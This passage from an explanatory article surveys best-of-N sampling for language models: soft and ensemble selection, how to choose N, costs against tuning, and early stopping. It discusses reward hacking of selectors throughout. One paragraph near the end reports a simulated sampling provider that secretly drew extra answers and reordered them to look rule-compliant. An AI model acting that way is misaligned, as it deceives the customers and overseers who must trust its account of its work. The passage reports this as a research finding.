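where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. With five samples and T = 1 the limit is 0.05 nats, so soft best-of-5 closely imitates the ideal result of mild KL-penalised training without any training. At T = 0.1 the limit is above 1,000 nats and guarantees nothing. But the tilted distribution is itself open to reward hacking, as the example of the useless answer shows.

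Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, found in theory and in experiments that soft selection reduces over-optimisation, especially when the reward model is poor. Khalaf and colleagues measured the effect with 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They made the selector's scores perfect except among the top few per cent, where a higher score meant lower true quality. When the top 5% of answers were mis-scored in this way, soft selection with the best temperature gave about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-N when N was roughly 50 or more.

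That gain is measured against plain best-of-N at the same N, rather than at the N where plain best-of-N performs best. In a more realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on labels from a larger one and used them to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When the true reward under plain best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, soft selection with a well-chosen temperature reached the peak without the later decline. When the reward model disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best setting gave its scores no weight. Soft selection needs only the reward model's scores, but finding a good temperature requires true labels.

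### Staying close to the reference model

Another approach changes the score instead of how the program picks the winner. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) describes Jinnai and colleagues' regularised best-of-N as adding a term that favours answers typical of the reference model. It comes in two versions.

The simpler version adds a multiple of the answer's log-probability under the reference model to its score. An answer that the generator would almost never write then needs a much higher original score to win. But the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the term also favours short answers. For example, if candidates 5, 3 and 1 have log-probabilities of −42, −40 and −8 and the term has a weight of 0.1, their totals are −2.2, −2.1 and −1.6. The right answer (candidate 3) now beats the overrated one (candidate 5), but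 both lose to candidate 1, "The tree is dying." Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in their own method by averaging the log-probability over the answer's tokens. The simpler version also needs access to the reference model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

Jinnai and colleagues' main version rewards an answer for being similar to the other candidates, an idea from a translation method called minimum Bayes risk decoding. The other candidates serve as a sample of what the reference model usually writes, so this version needs no probabilities. Comparing every pair takes ten comparisons for five candidates and 2,016 for 64.

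Both versions rely on the assumption that the selector makes its worst errors on unusual answers. They would help against a bizarre answer with an extreme score, but not against a common misconception. If most of the candidates said that the red pigment had been in the leaf all summer, that wrong explanation would score higher on similarity. Either version would help little at N = 5, because bizarre answers rarely turn up among so few candidates and four other answers give only a rough idea of what is typical.

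### Combining several scorers

An ensemble combines the scores of several models, in the hope that if one model overrates an answer, the others will not. Wang and colleagues take a weighted sum of the scores, with a separate weight for each model. The scorers can be reward models or ordinary language models, whose log-probability for an answer serves as the score. The generator can be one of the scorers, so the log-probability version of regularised best-of-N is a special case of this method. A weight can be negative, which makes a scorer useful even if it usually gives wrong answers higher scores than right ones.

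The researchers set the weights on 200 GSM8K questions with known answers and tested them on the other 1,119. They used four small language models as scorers, and each of the four in turn as the generator. The table gives accuracy averaged over N from 20 to 200. The plain best-of-N column shows the best result from any single scorer or from the simple sum of their scores.

| Generator | One sample | Plain best-of-N | Weighted ensemble |
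|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

The ensemble gained up to 3.4 points, but nothing when the strongest model wrote the answers. It needed the labels to calibrate its weights, since giving every scorer a weight of 1 did worse than the best plain best-of-N with all four generators. When Qwen2 wrote the answers, the calibrated weights were 35.0 for Phi-3.5-mini and −9.4 for Gemma-3, so the ensemble relied mostly on its best member.

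As with judges, adding scorers helps much less when they make the same mistakes. For questions with two possible answers, Wang and colleagues derive the accuracy of m equally good scorers as

Φ(√(m / (σ²(1 + η(m − 1)))))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ² measures each scorer's noise and η is the correlation between their errors. If one scorer alone is right 70% of the time, five with independent errors are right 88% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, five reach only 75%, and no number of scorers can exceed 77%. Eisenstein and colleagues, whom Huang and colleagues cite, concluded that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

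Unlike a penalty, an ensemble can help at N = 5, because it improves the ranking. Suppose again that a single selector's score correlates 0.6 with quality, so that best-of-5 improves quality by 0.70 standard deviations. Averaging five such selectors would raise the gain to 1.00 if their errors were independent, but only to 0.81 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. A single selector choosing from seven answers would do about as well as the correlated ensemble.

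If every scorer rates polished programs above correct ones, positive weights cannot remove that bias. A negative weight could, if one of the scorers responded mainly to polish and the labelled examples showed this.

### Finding the point where hacking begins

The simplest remedy is to keep plain best-of-N and choose N well. The selector's own scores are no help, because the winner's average score always rises with N. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, therefore uses a set of answers that have both a selector score and a true reward. It converts the scores to quantiles and looks for the N at which a small increase would leave average true quality unchanged:

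∫ Q(u) · (1 + N log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0, for u from 0 to 1

A slight increase in N moves probability from answers below the quantile e^(−1/N) (0.82 at N = 5) to answers above it. This helps if the answers above have higher average true quality than those below, with each answer weighted by how much its probability changes. The equation can have several solutions, so the quality at each is worth checking.

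HedgeTune can also set the temperature of soft best-of-N, or the average number of samples in best-of-Poisson, a variant that draws one plus a Poisson-distributed number of samples for each prompt. This lets developers adjust the strength of selection smoothly instead of in whole samples. If rewards are uniformly distributed, best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the average score it achieves. But at an average of five samples, its win rate by the selector's scores is 81.1%, slightly below best-of-5's 83.3%. Too high an average also leads to reward hacking.

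HedgeTune's main drawback is that it needs true rewards. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a language-model judge or a larger reward model could supply them in a one-time calibration. The method would then protect only against errors that the selector does not share with that judge or larger model.

### Choosing N with few labels

In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of labelled answers needed per prompt to one. They weighted each labelled answer by N·uᴺ⁻¹, where u is its quantile among answers to the same prompt, so that the weighted answers represent the winners of best-of-N. They estimated u from extra unlabelled samples. The full estimator, which needs no likelihoods, also predicts the rewards of the unlabelled answers and uses the labelled ones to correct those predictions, which reduces noise.

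The researchers then choose N in three steps:

1. They estimate the improvement over a single sample for N = 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256.
2. For each N, they calculate a lower confidence bound on the improvement. The bounds are strict enough to hold for all the values of N together with a probability of about 95%.
3. They pick the N with the highest lower bound, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero.

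They tested this on GSM8K with three generators and two reward models. They used 3,973 labelled answers to choose N and measured the results on 1,319 separate questions. Accuracy fell at large N with the weaker reward model, OASST. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a single sample, in percentage points. The last two columns are averages over 100 runs, each with different labelled answers.

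| Generator and reward model | Always N = 256 | N with the highest estimate | N with the highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, OASST | +4.2 | +4.5 | +4.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, OASST | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, OASST | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Skywork | +23.7 | +22.9 | +20.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | +15.9 | +15.1 | +14.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Skywork | +3.1 | +2.9 | +2.2 |

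The lower bound mainly prevented losses. For Qwen with OASST, a single sample worked best. Picking the highest estimate did worse than a single sample in 73% of runs, compared with 14% for the lower bound. With Skywork, the better reward model, more samples did no harm, and using the lower bound lowered results by one to three points.

The 14% is well above the 5% that the researchers aimed for, because their guarantee holds only with enough data. At N = 256, the few labelled answers near the top of the ranking carry almost all the weight, so the 3,973 labels give an effective sample size of only about 25 and the confidence bounds are unreliable. When the researchers added N = 512 to the options, the share of harmful choices for Qwen with OASST rose from 14% to 33%. Excluding very large values of N is therefore a useful precaution.

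The same problem is much smaller at N = 5, where labelled answers keep about 36% of their value. A few thousand labels are enough to check whether best-of-5 is clearly better than a single sample. The check is worth making because, for Qwen with OASST, a rule that relied only on predicted rewards typically chose N = 4 and lowered accuracy in every run, by 0.3 points on average.

Replacing the reward model made far more difference than adjusting N. For Gemma, no rule for choosing N gained more than five points with OASST, while even the most cautious rule in the table gained more than 20 with Skywork. If researchers use true labels to improve best-of-N in a comparison with an RLAIF-tuned model, they should also use those labels to improve the tuned model, for example to decide when to stop training.

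## What does best-of-N cost, and when is tuning cheaper?

For every answer, best-of-5 takes about five times as much computation as a single sample. Tuning takes a lot of computation once, then adds little to each answer. For equal quality, tuning therefore takes less computation overall if a service gives enough answers before it needs to tune again.

### Counting the work

A best-of-5 answer takes five generations, five scorings and, if the samples can share it, one reading of the prompt. If reading costs p, generating an answer costs g and scoring it costs s, then:

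one sample: p + g

best-of-5: p + 5g + 5s

Scoring usually takes less computing time than generation, because a reward model processes a whole answer in one pass while the generator needs a separate pass for every token. Scoring can take more time if the selector is much larger than the generator or writes out its reasoning before grading.

### Waiting time

Generating five samples doesn't have to take five times as long as generating one. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, point out that waiting time hardly depends on N when samples are generated in parallel, although a large N may need several graphics processors (GPUs). In their tests, one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory could complete 120 answers at once. Generating only a few answers at a time leaves part of a GPU's capacity unused, so four more samples cost almost nothing on an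 otherwise idle machine, but on a busy server they take up capacity that could have served other users.

Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, give three reasons why larger batches can still be slower. First, a batch finishes only when its slowest answer does. If answer times are normally distributed with a mean of 5 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, the slowest of five takes 6.7 seconds on average. Second, some samples may have to queue if the server is full, and in the worst case the wait approaches the sum of all five times. Third, each extra sample slows the others slightly, though five make little difference to a server already handling hundreds.

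Users may notice the delay more than these figures suggest. A chat service can show a single answer as the model writes it, but with best-of-5 it can't show anything until the selector has scored all the candidates.

### The break-even point

Suppose tuning costs T, and a single answer from the tuned model is as good as a best-of-5 answer from the untuned one. Each best-of-5 answer costs 4g + 5s more than a tuned answer, so tuning pays for itself after

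T / (4g + 5s)

answers. For example, if T is $2,000, g is $0.002 and s is $0.0002, best-of-5 costs an extra $0.009 per answer, and the break-even point is about 222,000 answers. If both methods use the same reward model, the cost of training it cancels out. T could also be the cost of distilling best-of-5 into the model.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

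| Change to the example | Answers before tuning is cheaper |
|---|---|
| No change | 222,000 |
| Best-of-2 is enough to match the tuned model | 833,000 |
| Matching it takes best-of-16 | 60,000 |
| Scoring costs as much as generation | 111,000 |
| Reading the prompt costs $0.01, and the samples can't share it | 41,000 |
| The tuned model's answers are twice as long | 286,000 |

The most important assumption is equal quality, so N should be the smallest number of samples that matches the tuned model. That number varies widely between studies. In *UltraFeedback*, best-of-2 came within the margin of error of the PPO-tuned model, so selection would stay cheaper for a long time. In *AlpacaFarm*, even best-of-1024 did slightly worse than PPO. At the prices in the example, 1,024 samples cost about $2.25 more per answer than a single sample, so tuning would pay for itself after fewer than 900 answers.

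The last row of the table is also realistic, because PPO more than doubled the length of answers in *AlpacaFarm*, and the tuned model generates the extra text with every answer.

Best-of-5 is easier to adapt when a company changes what it wants from its answers, because it needs only a new scorer, while a tuned model needs a new scorer and another round of tuning. At 500,000 answers a year, best-of-5 costs an extra $4,500 in the example, so tuning is cheaper only if the company does it at most twice a year. If those answers go to 50 customers with different preferences, tuning a separate model for each would cost $100,000, while with best-of-5, 50 scorers could share one generator.

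### Dropping weak candidates early

One way to reduce the cost is to stop generating answers that have started badly. Sun and colleagues call their version speculative rejection:

1. The program starts many more answers than the GPU has memory to finish.
2. When memory is nearly full, a reward model scores the unfinished answers, and the program drops the lowest-scoring share, such as half.
3. The remaining answers continue, with further rounds of rejection whenever memory runs short.
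4. The program returns the highest-scoring finished answer.

This works because the score of an unfinished answer helps predict its final score. For one prompt, the researchers generated 1,000 answers and scored each after 256 tokens. If they had known the right cut-off in advance, they could have saved about 85% of the tokens without losing the best answer. In practice the right cut-off is unknown, and the method sometimes drops the answer that would have scored highest.

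With one generator and reward model, speculative rejection on a single GPU reached a score that best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach in a similar time. GPT-4-Turbo also compared the answers from speculative rejection with those from best-of-120. The table gives the win rates.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-120 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Best-of-3,840 | 76.1% | 59.2% | 53.4% |
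| Speculative rejection | 69.4% | 73.6% | 55.5% |

Compared with best-of-3,840, the method lost some quality on Mistral-7B but did better on the other two models. It gained least on the instruction-tuned model, whose answers were usually shorter and left less time for rejection.

These results don't carry over to N = 5. Five answers fit in memory, so the procedure would never reject any of them. A simpler version could drop three of the five answers halfway through. It would generate the equivalent of 3.5 full answers instead of five, or 30% fewer, but it would also have to score unfinished answers. Reward models usually train on complete answers, so those early scores would be less reliable.

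The generator can also predict, without a reward model, whether its answer is worth continuing. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) cites work in which a model did this by generating one extra token, and 50% to 75% of samples could be stopped early with little loss of performance.

### Stopping when an answer is good enough

Another approach is to generate answers one at a time and stop when another is unlikely to be worth its cost. If the best answer so far is at quantile u of the model's answers, the next one beats it with probability 1 − u, by an average of (1 − u)/2. The expected gain is therefore

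(1 − u)² / 2

The expected gain from one more sample is 0.08 at u = 0.6 and 0.005 at u = 0.9. The best rule is to stop sampling as soon as this gain falls below the cost of a sample, measured on the same scale.

Accepting the first answer that scores in the top third of the model's answers matches best-of-5's average quantile with three samples on average, 40% fewer. Jacobson and colleagues derive the general reduction, 1/2 − 1/(2N), which is the largest that any rule based on the scores of finished answers can achieve at the same average quantile. But drawing samples one at a time makes users wait longer. The average wait is 15 seconds if each sample takes 5 seconds. Some users wait much longer than average, because 13% of prompts need more than five samples.

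A real system has to estimate the cut-off for each prompt. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, draw a minimum number of samples, estimate the upper part of the distribution from them, then update the cut-off after each new sample. For most quality targets, they matched ordinary best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer samples. The savings were larger for stricter targets, which require a larger N.

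*BEACON*, a similar method, starts with three samples and assumes that scores are normally distributed. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, compared it with best-of-32 on AlpacaEval 2:

| Generator | One sample | Best-of-32 | BEACON | BEACON's average number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.0% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.5% | 36.0% | 33.5% | 7.8 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 82.0% | 94.0% | 92.8% | 4.0 |

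The number of samples fell by 55% to 88%, while the win rate fell by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. The comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction in samples came from stopping at the right time, because a fixed best-of-8 might have done nearly as well on Qwen2.5-7B. The sample count also leaves out the compute used by the selector, which had 70 billion parameters, ten times as many as Qwen2.5-7B.

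*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) reduces waiting time by drawing samples in small batches. Its reward model learns from comparisons in which the labeler can reject every answer, so a score above zero means the answer is acceptable. After each batch, the program returns the best answer so far if it passes a threshold. Otherwise, it draws another batch until the budget runs out.

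With a threshold of zero, two batches of 16 took 6.16 seconds on average, compared with 7.98 seconds for best-of-32, and the system still recognised 95.4% of the acceptable answers. With a stricter threshold, it accepted 63 unacceptable answers instead of 210, but recognised only 65.7% of the acceptable ones. These results come from a narrow test in which a model with 270 million parameters wrote positive film reviews and a sentiment classifier simulated the labelers.

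The same idea could work with five samples. A program could draw two answers and draw three more only if neither was acceptable. If the first two were enough for 60% of prompts, the average would be 3.2 samples per prompt.

Jacobson and colleagues allow at most two batches. Their program uses the first batch's scores, and the time it took, to decide whether to draw a second and how large to make it. A slow first batch makes a second less likely. They simulated the method with 24 combinations of generator, reward model and prompts. When waiting time wasn't counted, it matched best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer samples. The next table shows how much the method reduces the combined total of samples and waiting time when each second of waiting counts as much as 10 or 100 extra samples.

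| How waiting time depends on batch size | 1 second = 10 samples | 1 second = 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| It partly grows with batch size | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| It is proportional to batch size | 14.0% | 28.2% |

Stopping early has almost no benefit when the server can run the whole batch in parallel, because a second batch adds delay that a larger first batch would have avoided. Servers can usually run all five samples of best-of-5 at once, so an interactive service gains little from stopping early. Using fewer samples matters more for overnight jobs, where nobody is waiting.

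### More samples for harder prompts

A system with many prompts can also keep the total number of samples fixed and divide them unevenly. Suppose it has ten samples for two programming problems, and the generator solves one problem 95% of the time and the other 5%. With five samples each, it almost always solves the first and solves the second 23% of the time. If it tries each once and uses the rest on whatever remains unsolved, its chance of solving the second rises to 36%.

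*ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) extends this idea to reward model scores. It draws an equal number of samples for every prompt, estimates each prompt's score distribution, and then gives the remaining samples one by one to the prompt with the highest expected gain. With an average budget of 120 samples per prompt, it was competitive with dividing a 20% larger budget equally. Estimating the distributions took 90 of those 120 samples, so the method would be impractical with a budget of five. It also needs several prompts at once, so it can't save samples on a single question.

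Extra samples can help more on moderately hard prompts than on the hardest ones. For a problem that the generator solves with probability p, a fifth attempt adds p(1 − p)⁴ to the chance of success. This gain peaks at 8.2 percentage points when p = 0.2, and falls to about one point at p = 0.01 and almost nothing at p = 0.95. *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?* (Bae, 2026) finds that in route-planning problems, the benefit of uneven budgets depends on how much the problems differ in difficulty, and notes a parallel result for language models.

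*Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026) tested budgets closer to five samples per prompt, with a maximum of eight. Many problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, received fewer than eight samples, but most GSM8K problems received all eight. Ordinary best-of-3 and best-of-5 did worse than the adaptive method. The paper attributes this to selectors that use the candidates poorly, so extra samples add plausible wrong answers.

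### Where each method is practical

Best-of-N sampling may be the only option when a company can use a model only through an interface and the provider doesn't offer tuning. The company can still request five answers and score them with its own reward model. If the interface returns only one answer per request, the company may have to pay for the prompt five times. Dropping candidates midway is also harder, because it requires control over generation.

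If the provider does the sampling and bills for each answer, the customer may not be able to tell whether the provider stopped when it should have. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) simulated a provider told to stop at the first answer above a set score. The provider instead generated extra answers and tried to reorder them so that the sequence still appeared to follow the rule. The paper leaves a reliable audit for adaptive best-of-N to future work. Customers can avoid the problem by requesting answers one at a time and applying the rule themselves, but this takes longer.

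Best-of-N needs little specialised software. TRL, a library for training language models, includes a sampler that draws four answers by default. Hugging Face's *Best of N sampling* documentation lists the sampler as deprecated since version 0.24.0 and due for removal in 0.25.0, but gives no reason.

Long agent runs are a harder case because each candidate may take hours and many calls to other software. *GainCtrl* (2026) reduces this work by predicting at checkpoints how much an attempt could still improve the result, and stopping it if the predicted gain is below a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, the researchers replayed recorded runs with limits of 1 to 15 attempts and rejected any value that lost more quality than they allowed at any of those limits.

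Lower costs don't help if an agent's actions can't be undone. If an agent sends an email in each of five attempts, all five emails go out, whichever attempt the selector picks. WebGPT could use best-of-64 because its attempts mainly searched and read web pages. For other tasks, developers can run the attempts in separate copies of the environment, or have the selector choose among five plans before the agent acts, though it then has to choose without any results to judge. A tuned agent that makes one attempt avoids the duplicate actions but can still make an irreversible mistake.
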